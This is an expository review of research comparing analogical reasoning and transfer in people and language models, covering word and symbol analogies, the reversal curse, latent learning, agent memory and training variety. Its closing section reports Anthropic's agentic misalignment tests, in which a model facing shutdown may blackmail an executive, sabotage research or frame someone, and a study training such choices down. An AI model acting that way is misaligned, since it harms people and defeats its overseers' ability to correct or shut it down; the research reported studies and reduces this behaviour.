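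The scoring and test conditions probably made the models look somewhat worse. If `a b` changes to `a c`, one can argue that `g h` should change to `g c`, because the change replaces the last letter with *c*. Stevenson and colleagues marked such literal answers wrong. These answers made up between 5% and 21% of each model's responses, while people never gave them. The researchers also limited each answer to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to work through a puzzle in writing before answering, as newer models often do.

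### Relating words to symbols

Letter puzzles involve almost no meaning. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces puzzles in which the solver must relate the meanings of words to rows of symbols. In one, "square" goes with `C C C`, "rectangle" with `c c c` and "circle" with `C C`, and the solver has to say what goes with "oval". A rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle, so the answer is `c c`.

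They gave such puzzles to 194 people, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, and to seven models. GPT-3 got only about half of the basic puzzles right. GPT-4 (2023), Claude 3 Opus (2024) and Llama 3.1 405B (2024) did not do reliably worse than people. The differences appeared when Musker and colleagues changed how they presented the puzzles:

- When they put the same rows in a different order, people did as well as before, but all three models did much worse.
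- When they removed the words, the symbols alone were enough to suggest the answer. People and GPT-4 gave it about 90% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus about 80%.
- When they used unrelated words, such as "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug", people scored about 15 points lower than on the basic puzzles. Claude 3 Opus scored about 50 points lower and GPT-4 about 60.
- When only the last word was unrelated, such as "lime" instead of "oval", people did badly too, scoring about 50 points lower than with no words at all.

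People apparently ignored the words when none of them made sense together, whereas the models kept using them. Only 14 people received puzzles made entirely of unrelated words, so it is uncertain how much human performance dropped. The last result also shows that misleading words can affect people if most of the puzzle looks meaningful.

In Musker and colleagues' second experiment, solvers had to identify the relevant features of each word. For example, "horse" might be paired with four stars, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. The number of symbols matches the number of legs, and mammals get stars, so "human" is paired with two stars. Claude 3 Opus did not differ reliably from people in any version of this task. GPT-4 did better than people when both features were categories (about 70% against 40%), but got only 20% to 30% right when the answer depended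 on a number. It also failed a simple check of its ability to produce the right number of characters, so it probably struggled with counting rather than analogy.

The Structure-Mapping Engine needed a person to write suitable descriptions for it, which was Chalmers, French and Hofstadter's main objection. Claude 3 Opus had to identify the relevant features without being told that legs mattered rather than fur or diet, and it did so about as often as students did.

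Musker and colleagues also argue for judging models and people by the same standard. Psychologists accept that a person may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure, or pass it by a shortcut. With models, researchers often consider that a success may come from a shortcut, but treat a failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Two stories and two problems

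In everyday life, people have to decide which of several past cases fits a new problem. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, built this choice into Gick and Holyoak's design by using two sources and two targets. One source was the radiation problem, presented as a story with its solution. The other was a story about dolphins that illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only from the cases that can still be observed. A familiar example is the belief that dolphins rescue swimmers, which persists because any swimmers they push out to sea never return to contradict it.

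In one of the target business problems, a city factory has trouble getting its supplies, and the solution is to split them up and have them converge, like the rays. In the other, a human resources department has to notice survivorship bias in the results of a pilot study. The story that helps with one problem is a distraction for the other.

The participants were 199 business-school students. They had three minutes to read and summarise each story, then six minutes to work on one of the problems. Some received the hint that they could use one of the stories, without being told which. Eight models went through the same steps, 16 times for each problem with the hint and 16 times without it, giving 512 responses. GPT-4 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 from December 2024, and Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 3 mini and o3-mini from 2025. The last three are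 reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering.

With a hint, 9% of people (four of 46) solved the factory problem, compared with 6% without one. For the personnel problem, the figures were 37% (17 of 46) and 20%. Sen and colleagues give the reasoning models' success rate with a hint as 60% to 80% in one place and 60% to 100% in another. Grok 3 mini reached 100%. Even with a hint, most of the other models solved the factory problem only 10% to 50% of the time.

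Sen and colleagues also used precision and recall to measure whether people and models chose the right story. We can calculate both from the answers of the 107 people who had no hint.

| People without a hint | Radiation story | Dolphin story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the story where it fits (true positives) | 3 | 13 |
| Did not use it where it fits (false negatives) | 45 | 46 |
| Used it where it does not fit (false positives) | 4 | 0 |
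| Did not use it where it does not fit (true negatives) | 55 | 48 |

Precision is the share of uses that were right:

true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

For the dolphin story this is 13 ÷ 13, or 100%. For the radiation story it is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. Recall is the share of opportunities that people took:

true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

This gives 13 ÷ 59, or 22%, for the dolphin story and 3 ÷ 48, or 6%, for the radiation story. Overall accuracy is less useful. People used or rejected the radiation story correctly in 58 of 107 cases (54%), but someone who never used it would have been right in 59.

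With a hint, people's precision was between 0.70 and 0.75 and their recall between 0.20 and 0.40. Nearly all the models had a recall of about 1.0, so they hardly ever missed a story that fitted, but most of them also used stories that did not fit. Only the reasoning models came close to people's precision, reaching up to 90%. Mistral 7B scored zero on both measures.

The models had high recall when given the hint, but without it every model except Gemma 3 had a recall near zero, even though both stories were in the prompt. This looks much like the human pattern, in which people remember a story but don't think of using it. The comparison is rough, though, because the figures come from asking people and models afterwards whether they had used a story, and a model's answer may not reflect how it reached its solution.

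The hint may also have inflated recall. A model that reported using both stories every time would have perfect recall but only 50% precision. Sen and colleagues suspect something like this happened, because the models tended to treat the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy whether or not one fitted.

### False analogies and low human scores

Sen and colleagues examined 82 cases in which a model was given a hint but applied the wrong story. Some of these mistakes were based on little more than a shared word. For example, a story that mentioned targeted beams led one model to propose "targeted training programs". People and most of the non-reasoning models often made such surface errors, especially on the personnel problem.

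Half or more of the reasoning models' errors involved a mistaken structure. Typically, the model took the splitting of one strong beam into several weak ones as a sign that one programme does not suit everyone, and recommended separate training for each department. That plan is coherent and has a real parallel in the story, but it misses the flaw in the pilot study. The students who read about the general's tunnel and then proposed operating on the tumour made a similar mistake, since they too mapped the story well but arrived at a solution the problem ruled out.

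Sen and colleagues suggest that companies should have models propose many analogies and people reject the bad ones. The evidence that people are good at rejecting them is fairly thin. In the experiment, only seven people used the radiation story without a hint, and four of them used it for the wrong problem. No participant had to judge a model's suggestions, and people might well find a coherent but mistaken analogy persuasive.

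The models' lead on solutions is also hard to interpret, because the people did so badly. In Gick and Holyoak's fourth experiment, 11 of 12 students given a hint found the convergence solution to the tumour problem. In Sen and colleagues' study, four of 46 people found it for the factory problem. Sen and colleagues think the low rates are partly due to people having to choose between two stories. The time limit and the unfamiliar problem may also have contributed.

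The scoring adds more uncertainty. GPT-5 (2025) scored each answer on whether it contained the expected chain of causes. Its scores matched earlier human coding for up to 93% of the models' answers but only 82% of people's. An 18% disagreement rate could greatly change the result when only 9% of people solve a problem.

Familiarity is less of a concern here than with the radiation problem alone, because the solver has to apply the story to a factory that is not in any textbook. But survivorship bias is a standard topic in statistics and business courses, and some models recognised it in the personnel problem without a hint. They may have solved that problem from general knowledge without using the dolphin story. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a correct solution does not establish that transfer took place.

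### Recognising stories with the same point

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, used a task closer to the soundness ratings that Gentner and colleagues collected for the hawk stories. Given a short story that a person had written to illustrate a proverb, a model had to score 20 others by how closely they paralleled it. The right matches illustrated the same proverb, often with quite different characters and events. Some of the wrong ones looked similar to the first story but had a different moral.

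GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, gave a true match a higher score than a false one about 89% of the time. Two small Llama 3 models from 2024 did so 49% and 45% of the time, no better than guessing. So the stronger models, like Gentner's students, could usually distinguish a true match from surface similarity when given the stories. The experiment did not test whether they would retrieve the matching story without being given it.

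McGovern and colleagues also tested whether the small models contained information that they did not use in their answers. They trained a probe, a simple program that reads a particular fact from the numbers inside a network. They measured the results by mean average precision, which is 1 when every true match ranks above every false one. For the proverb stories, the probe scored 0.35, about the same as the small models' answers.

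On another task, finding phrases that mirror one another in Augustine's Latin sermons, the probe scored 0.93, while the small models scored only about 0.18 when asked directly. McGovern and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have knowledge that prompting does not bring out. But mirrored phrases usually stand close together, and ranking phrases by distance alone scored 0.98. The probe may mostly have relied on each phrase's position in the sermon. The prompts listed the phrases in random order, so the models could not use position when answering.

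### Where a model represents a relation and where it loses it

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. Changing these numbers and seeing whether the model's answer changes gives stronger evidence than a probe. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied these numbers in Llama 2 13B (2023), Gemma 7B (2024) and Qwen2.5 14B (2024).

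The models had to complete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". Lee and colleagues left out any analogy that a model could complete without the first pair, and any that relied on facts the model had not learned. For each model, they then compared 500 analogies it completed correctly with 500 it got wrong.

They first cut the connections between the end of the prompt and earlier parts of it. Cutting off "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers hurt the model's performance a lot, while cutting off "Persuasion" had little effect. This suggests that by those layers the model has already collected the relevant information about the first pair at the position of "Jane Austen".

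Lee and colleagues then copied the numbers from these positions into another prompt that led the model to describe their content in words. The descriptions included facts about the people and books whether or not the model had completed the analogy correctly. The relation, "author of", appeared much less often when the model had failed.

Lee and colleagues used two repairs to help locate the failures. They began by replacing the first pair with one from an analogy the model had solved, such as another novel and its author. This corrected 32% to 38% of the errors, depending on the model. For the remaining errors, they copied the numbers from the position of "Jane Austen" to the position of "as", which links the two halves. This corrected 26% to 38% of the remaining errors. In these cases, the model had apparently represented something useful but not passed it on to where it was needed. The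 second range is probably somewhat too high, because Lee and colleagues reported the best result from many combinations of layers. Together, the two repairs left 38% to 50% of the errors unexplained.

Lee and colleagues say that people, in contrast, mainly struggle to find the relation and can apply it fairly easily. That may be true of short word analogies, but not of analogies in general. Half of Novick and Holyoak's students failed to fully transfer the method from the garden problem to the marching band problem, even after being told which numbers corresponded.

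Lee and colleagues found something that resembles structural alignment when models compare stories. For each word in one story, they found the word in another story that the model represented with the most similar numbers, then counted the pairs in which each word was the other's best match. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When a model chose the right story, that story had more of these mutual matches with the first story than the decoy did, even though the decoy shared many of the first story's nouns. When the model chose wrongly, the decoy often had more. The matches might help produce the choice, or both might depend on something else in the model.

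Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small networks from scratch to watch such an ability develop. The networks were transformers, the design used in large language models. They learned invented facts about 20 items in two groups of ten. The relations within one group exactly matched those within the other, so every item had a counterpart, as the sun corresponds to the nucleus in Gentner's example. The training data included most of the counterpart pairs, and the networks had to work out the rest.

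The networks first memorised the facts, then learned to combine two facts into a new one, and only later found the missing counterparts. By that time, items and their counterparts had moved closer together in the network. Minegishi and colleagues measured this by adding up the squared distances between them:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i and h_j are the lists of numbers that represent an item and its counterpart. E fell before the answers improved. The network then found a counterpart by something close to simple addition:

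e_t ≈ e_s + f

where e_s stands for the item in the source group, e_t for its counterpart in the target group, and f for a special symbol that asks for the counterpart. The same step f works for every item because the two groups have taken on the same arrangement.

Learning to draw analogies was much more fragile than learning to combine facts. It failed when there were too few relations to tell the items apart, and making the network bigger did not always help. Minegishi and colleagues gave two Gemma 2 models from 2024 a small puzzle of the same kind in the prompt. The models' representations of counterparts again moved closer together, now from layer to layer, as the right answer became more likely.

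Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational. The special symbol also serves as a cue to look for a counterpart, much like a hint to a student to use the story. Networks without the symbol could still learn to find counterparts, but less easily.

### Learning by acting

In all these tests, the prompt contained everything the model needed. In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead gave four models from late 2025 a task whose structure the models had to discover by trial and error. A virtual room has seven levers and a locked door. On each attempt, the player pushes two levers and then tries the door. Every room has three solutions, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all.

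In some rooms, one lever frees three others, any of which then releases the door. In others, any of three levers frees the same final lever. A new room with the same structure has its levers in different places, so only the pattern of the old solutions still works. Xiang and colleagues gave the models a written list of the solutions to an earlier room and compared the models with people from a 2018 study, who had worked through an earlier room themselves.

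| Average attempts | No earlier room | After an earlier room | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 | −18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +11% |

Only people and Gemini improved reliably with an earlier room. Three of the models needed fewer attempts than people even without one, so they were able to do the task. With the earlier room, people found their first solution in the new room after 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0. None of the models found the first solution reliably faster, but Gemini found the second in 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3, close to the minimum of one.

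Xiang and colleagues conclude that there is a qualitative gap between people, who bring an abstract schema to the new room, and models, which can use the old structure only after tying it to the new levers. This conclusion calls for caution because people had practised with the levers as well as learning the structure, and some of their early gain may come from that practice. Gemini also had less scope to improve, since without an earlier room it took 4.8 attempts to find its first solution, slightly fewer than people needed after an earlier room. Knowing the structure also doesn't reveal which lever to push first. It is most useful after one solution is known, which is when Gemini used it.

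GPT-5.2 also did worse with pictures than with text. From text, it found all three solutions in 100% of rooms with one structure and 67% of rooms with the other. From pictures, those figures fell to 39% and 10%. Gemini still succeeded every time with pictures.

Models' scores on tasks of this kind have risen quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of game-like environments whose rules and goals the player has to discover. When the foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, the best models scored between 70% and 100%, depending on the test setup.

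The models in the lock experiment were about a year older than these, and most of those in the other experiments were older still. Their failures with symbol alphabets, reordered rows or a first set of levers are therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. ARC-AGI-3 does not show whether the newest models transfer a structure either, because a model can do well on it by working out each environment from scratch. Researchers would have to compare the models' performance with and without an earlier example, as Xiang and colleagues did.

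## What models carry over from training compared with the prompt

Nearly all of Gick and Holyoak's students used the general's story when they had it in front of them or knew to look for it, but most failed to use it from memory without a hint. Language models show a similar gap. A model can often draw a conclusion from a fact in its prompt but not from the same fact learned in training, even though it can repeat the fact, much as the students could write out the story. The resemblance is limited because models also fail on questions that almost repeat the training sentence, where a person would hardly need a hint.

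### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, with the name and the description always in the same order. They then gave the models a description and asked for the name. The largest version of GPT-3 got 96.7% right when the description had come first in training and none right when the name had come first.

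In the second case, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a wrong one. If n is the right name, d the description and n′ a random name from the training data, then:

P(n | d) ≈ P(n′ | d)

Larger models had the same problem, and including other facts in both orders in the training data didn't help. Yet models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

A likely reason is that these models learn by predicting the next word. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains the model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may therefore change what the model stores about Barrington without changing what it stores about the film.

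GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as this one. It also differs from failing to think of the general's story, because the question "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" shares most of its content with the training sentence. A memory search based on surface similarity, like the first stage of MAC/FAC, should find that sentence. Yet the model, which can complete the sentence from its beginning, fails to recall it when prompted with its end.

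### People and models learning the same ranking

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught people and language models the same invented ranking of five chess players: Einstein, Elvis Presley and the presidents Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy. The learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and judged whether each was true. Each pair of names always appeared in the same order.

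The test covered all ten possible pairs in both orders, with both "better" and "worse", for a total of 40 statements. Eight of these had appeared in training, eight reversed the order of the names, and 24 compared players who were not neighbours. Someone who knew the trained statements and guessed the rest would therefore average 60%.

The 72 participants saw each training statement 20 times, and the analysis included the 54 who had learned them well. Han and McClelland fine-tuned each of three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 (DeepSeek 67B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B) on 12 versions of the ranking, five times per version.

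| Correct answers on the test | Einstein above Presley | Presley above Einstein |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 90% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned models | 79% | 73% |

The fine-tuned models got every trained statement right but did no better than guessing when the names were reversed. They did better on indirect comparisons, especially between the top and bottom players. That may be because those two are the easiest to learn, since the top player wins every comparison in training and the bottom player loses every one.

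The models did better when Han and McClelland put the training statements and their answers in the prompt instead, though still not as well as people. The models also did worse on some indirect comparisons when Presley ranked above Einstein, an order they would presumably not have predicted. People's scores dropped slightly too, but that drop could be due to chance.

The people who did best had turned the separate statements into a single ranking without being told to. Of the 54 people, 37 reported relying heavily on such a ranking during the test. These 37 scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and took about the same time over every kind of statement, while the others slowed down on reversed and indirect ones. When Han and McClelland put the finished ranking in the prompt, Llama 3.1 answered almost perfectly.

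The result fits the earlier evidence that how people encode material affects what they can do with it later, although a ranking of five named people is not a schema. It is only a correlation, and people who are good at this kind of task may also be more likely to make a ranking. The overall comparison probably favours people somewhat. The analysis excluded a quarter of them because they had not learned the training statements well enough, whereas every fine-tuned model had. People could also think between statements and before answering, while the experiment let models reason in writing only when the statements were in the prompt.

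### The same documents in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of learning more broadly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) the same documents either as fine-tuning data or in one long prompt. The model reversed facts about the invented celebrities almost perfectly when the documents were in the prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model chose names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the description.

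The gap was smaller in a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects. The researchers replaced the real words with invented ones so the model could not already know the facts. For instance, "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". After fine-tuning, the model did better than chance at reversing these facts, probably because related facts pointed to the answer. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may more easily conclude that eagles are birds if it has also learned that eagles have wings. When the training documents gave only one fact about a category, the model had difficulty inferring the others even from the prompt.

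Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by adding inferences to the training data. They had a model read the training documents in a prompt and write down what followed from them, including reversals. The model fine-tuned on the expanded data did about as well as the model with the documents in its prompt, and sometimes better. This is a little like a student working out the consequences of a lesson while studying it, but someone has to decide in advance which kinds of inference will be useful.

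### Information learned before anyone needs it

In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues connect these failures with experiments from the 1920s to the 1940s on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something they had no use for at the time.

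To test whether networks can do this, the researchers trained small transformers on thousands of codebooks, each pairing 40 symbols with code symbols. The training data included the codebooks and messages written in code, but some pairs never appeared in the messages. The networks could recite these pairs, and could use them when the codebook was in the prompt. Without the codebook, they almost always failed to use them to write a message. They had the same trouble with reversed facts, and with finding maze objects they had often passed but never had to look for.

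The researchers then put the relevant document from training back in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. The networks did very well on the codes and the reversals, and better than before in the mazes, though still far from perfectly. They also needed training in using information from a prompt. When no training document contained both a fact and its reversal, the networks got only about 12% of the reversals right, even with the relevant document in the prompt.

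This is like the effect of a hint on Gick and Holyoak's students, except that the students still had to recall the story, whereas Lampinen and colleagues found the right document and gave the network its full text. They deliberately left open how a system would find the document by itself, which is the step where people often fail.

### Recalling facts in writing before answering

A model might be able to do some of this itself by writing down what it knows before it answers. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) on two sets of invented facts. They then trained it to recall relevant facts in writing and reason about them, rewarding correct answers to questions about one set.

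This helped most when the model could reach an answer by combining facts. For example, if it had learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, it could write down both facts and conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. On these questions, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. The benefit carried over to the second set of facts, which the model had not practised reasoning about. Adding written-out inferences to the training data for the first set did not help with the second.

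Pure reversals remained difficult. When asked which person was the free-diver that swam with the Kraken, the model went through the people in its training data one by one, rejecting Cassidy Hammond because she was an architect and Tessa Montgomery because she was a hoverboard racer. This works because the model learned to recall descriptions from names. It did much better this way than without reasoning, but still much worse than with the facts in its prompt, because it sometimes recalled a description wrongly or never produced the right name. The model had only 120 names to search, and the method would be much less practical for searching everything a model has learned.

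Other researchers have tried to prevent the problem during training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' performance on reversals. Another method is to hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined what models learn from this second method. With the invented celebrities, the method raised correct reversals from near zero to 45% in one model and 86% in another. When the training never hid the name that the model later had to produce, the score fell to zero. In some cases, the models' internal representations of a fact and its reversal were no closer together than those of unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude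 that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. Their tests could have missed a more complicated link between the entries, but the result suggests that a model may answer a question in both directions without having a single, more general version of the fact.

### Giving a model a schema

Some researchers have tried to improve models' use of examples by explicitly asking for a schema. In *Schema for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) first had a model write a preliminary schema for a problem. They then gave it a similar problem with its answer and schema, and asked it to improve the preliminary schema and use the improved version to answer the original problem.

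Seven models, including GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small open-weight models, answered multiple-choice questions. For comparison, the models also answered with the same example but no schema, either with or without an explanation of the example's solution.

| Correct answers | Example only | Example and explanation | Example and schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 45.5% | 46.1% | 51.0% |
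| Statistics | 44.4% | 44.7% | 51.1% |
| Finance | 36.7% | 36.0% | 40.3% |

On average, the schema added 5.1 percentage points to the score with an explanation. The gain was 8.4 points for a small DeepSeek model but only 1.0 for GPT-4o, which could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues take the overall gain as evidence of "schema dormancy", meaning that models have useful abstract knowledge but don't use it unless prompted. If so, the models would be much like the students who needed a hint.

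A simpler explanation is that improving the schema may have helped mainly by letting the models work on the problem in writing, since in the main experiments they did not write out their reasoning when they answered. Psychologists faced the same difficulty when they tried to separate the benefit of comparing two stories from the benefit of spending longer on them.

Some of the schemas were also not very abstract. For a question about an electron and a positron that collide and produce two photons, the preliminary schema mostly repeated the particles' speeds and directions. The schemas helped most when the example was nearly the same as the question (6.5 points). When the example was quite different, the gain was 3.5 points and could have been chance. If the models were forming schemas like the one for convergence problems, one would hope for a clear benefit with different-looking examples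 too. Chen and colleagues chose the general form of the schemas by hand, so the main experiments did not test whether a model could find a suitable one in memory.

### Agents that keep lessons from earlier tasks

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can keep notes from earlier tasks in an external memory. For each new task, a program adds some of these notes to the agent's prompt. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one system, ReasoningBank, that stores general strategies drawn from an agent's successes and failures. Another survey, *From Storage to Experience* (2026), describes systems that compare successful attempts with failed ones to work out when a strategy applies.

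*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of note is most useful when the new task differs from the old ones. The agent, based on GPT-5 mini (2025), worked on six sets of programming tasks. For each set, it could use only notes from the other sets, and it had three attempts at each task.

| What the notes contained | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| No notes | 52.3% |
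| Every command and its result | 53.4% |
| Reusable series of steps | 53.8% |
| A summary of what happened and why | 54.6% |
| A general lesson, without details of the task | 56.0% |

More general notes helped the agent more, as we would expect from research on human schemas, but the differences are small. From the scores for each set, we calculate that the agent solved about 275 of 491 tasks with general lessons, 262 with full records and 257 with no notes.

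The lessons also differed from a schema like the one for convergence problems. Most of the benefit came from good working habits, such as checking the required format or writing a quick test before submitting a program. These habits are useful in almost any programming task and don't require the agent to recognise that two problems share a structure. Only 5.5% of the gains came from carrying over a strategy for a particular kind of problem.

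Retrieval is also a problem for external memory, as it is for people. The program turned the notes and a short plan for the new task into lists of numbers and chose the three notes whose lists were most similar to the plan's. This comparison is crude, like the first stage of MAC/FAC, and it sometimes found notes that looked relevant but led the agent to wrong assumptions. Full records could also do harm when the agent copied their details. In one case, it copied a command that no longer worked in the new setting.

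Kim and colleagues added a second stage, in which the model picked the three notes it judged most helpful from the 20 most similar. On three of the sets, this scored 59.8%, compared with 63.0% for taking the three most similar notes and 58.4% for using no notes. They suggest it is hard to tell at the start of a long task which notes will be needed later.

When a new task is very similar to an old one, the details of the old solution may help an agent more than a general lesson. The system in *Learning How to Remember* (2026) therefore uses detailed memories for similar tasks and abstract ones for less similar tasks. *Principles that Guide, Actions that Inform* (2026) describes a memory that keeps the full record of each attempt and builds procedures and general principles on top of it. A procedure there becomes a principle only if it has enough support.

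A stored lesson can also be wrong, and an agent that keeps applying it may repeat the same mistake, like the people who kept using the long formula for Luchins's water jars. The agent in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) stores records of what happened instead of lessons. It writes guidance from these records when a new task calls for it, then discards the guidance. Mistakes can still persist, because bad guidance affects what the agent does, and the agent may use the record of that attempt when it writes guidance for a later task.

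## How variety and stated principles in training affect AI systems

Notes in an external memory do not change a model's weights, so a developer who wants a lesson to become part of the model itself has to put it into the training data. The developer then faces choices similar to a teacher's, such as how much the examples should differ and whether to state the principle behind them. Two experiments with small networks, from 2022 and 2023, show what variety can achieve and one way it can fail.

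### From memorised tasks to unseen ones

In the later experiment, Allan Raventós, Mansheej Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict a number from a list of eight others. Each task had its own hidden list of eight weights, w. The prompt contained up to 16 inputs x with their answers y, which followed the rule:

y = w · x + noise

Each network had to predict the answer for a new input. The researchers trained each one on tasks from a fixed pool of anywhere from a few tasks to about a million, then tested it on tasks from outside the pool.

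Two methods work well in training. One is to memorise the pool and check which stored tasks fit the examples in the prompt. The best version of this method averages the stored tasks, giving task i a weight proportional to:

exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other method uses ridge regression, a standard statistical technique, to estimate the weights from the prompt alone, without using the pool.

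A simplified example of our own, with one weight instead of eight, shows the difference. Suppose the pool contains only the slopes 1 and 4, σ² is 0.25, and the prompt contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line with slope 2. The total squared error is 5 for slope 1 and 20 for slope 4, so the memorising method relies almost entirely on slope 1. For an input of 3, it predicts 3, but the right answer is 6. Ridge regression estimates the slope as (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) ÷ (1² + 2² + 0.25), or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7.

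With small pools of training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising method and failed on new tasks. Once the pool held more than about 16,000 (2¹⁴) tasks, they behaved like ridge regression and solved new tasks about as well as that method can. Because every pool was finite, a perfect memoriser would have made slightly smaller errors in training than ridge regression. The networks could solve new tasks because they did not reach that training optimum.

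Later work suggests that the threshold also depends on how long training lasts. Liam Carroll and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks trained on task pools of intermediate size first behaved like ridge regression and then, with more training, specialised in the tasks they had seen. The same year, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues explained such shifts as a trade-off between how well a method fits the training data and how complex it is. Memorising thousands of tasks is complex, so a network learns to do it only if the gain in accuracy is large enough.

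Variety helps with language too. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Andrew Lampinen describes an experiment in which Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed a rare English construction ("a beautiful five days") from a model's training data. The model still learned something about it from related constructions, and it learned more when those constructions had appeared with a greater variety of words.

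### The coin at the end of the level

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues (2022) showed that training can be very varied and still leave out the variation that matters. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a reward. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts and obstacles, but the coin was at the far right of every level.

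The researchers then put the coin elsewhere. The agents still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not reinforce one more than the other. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, just as reading more war stories would not help a reader form a schema without soldiers. Moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

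In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar error in the language model Gopher. They gave it example dialogues in which its replies were questions about the values of two unknown quantities, followed by the answer to a sum. A question had come before the answer in every example, and Gopher still produced a pointless one, such as "What's 6?", when a new sum had no unknowns.

Since then, researchers have tried to find the informative cases automatically. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in grid worlds on the levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible score. These tend to include the rare levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. The agents pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on randomly varied levels, although the method did not always find the best solution. The method also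 requires a correct reward in the rare levels, so somebody must already have specified what the agent should do there.

### Safe actions, reasons and advice

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced a similar problem with its safety training. When it trained Claude 4 in 2025, nearly all its examples of good conduct were ordinary chats. In tests where Claude acted as an agent with tools, it sometimes behaved very badly.

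In the best-known test, the model manages a fictional company's email. The emails show that an executive called Kyle is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or blackmail Kyle over the affair. Anthropic calls harmful choices of this kind agentic misalignment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these choices in Claude Sonnet 4. They mostly measured the average rate of these choices over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

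The researchers first trained the model on near copies of the tests. Claude wrote scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that assesses damaged ships has to compete with a rival system, and emails from staff suggest sabotaging the rival. The researchers kept only transcripts in which the AI avoided the unethical option. For a second set of transcripts, they added instructions that led the AI to discuss its values and obligations as well as act safely, then removed those instructions before training.

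| Training data | Approximate size | Misaligned choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No additional training | | 22% |
| Near copies, safe actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near copies, safe actions with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

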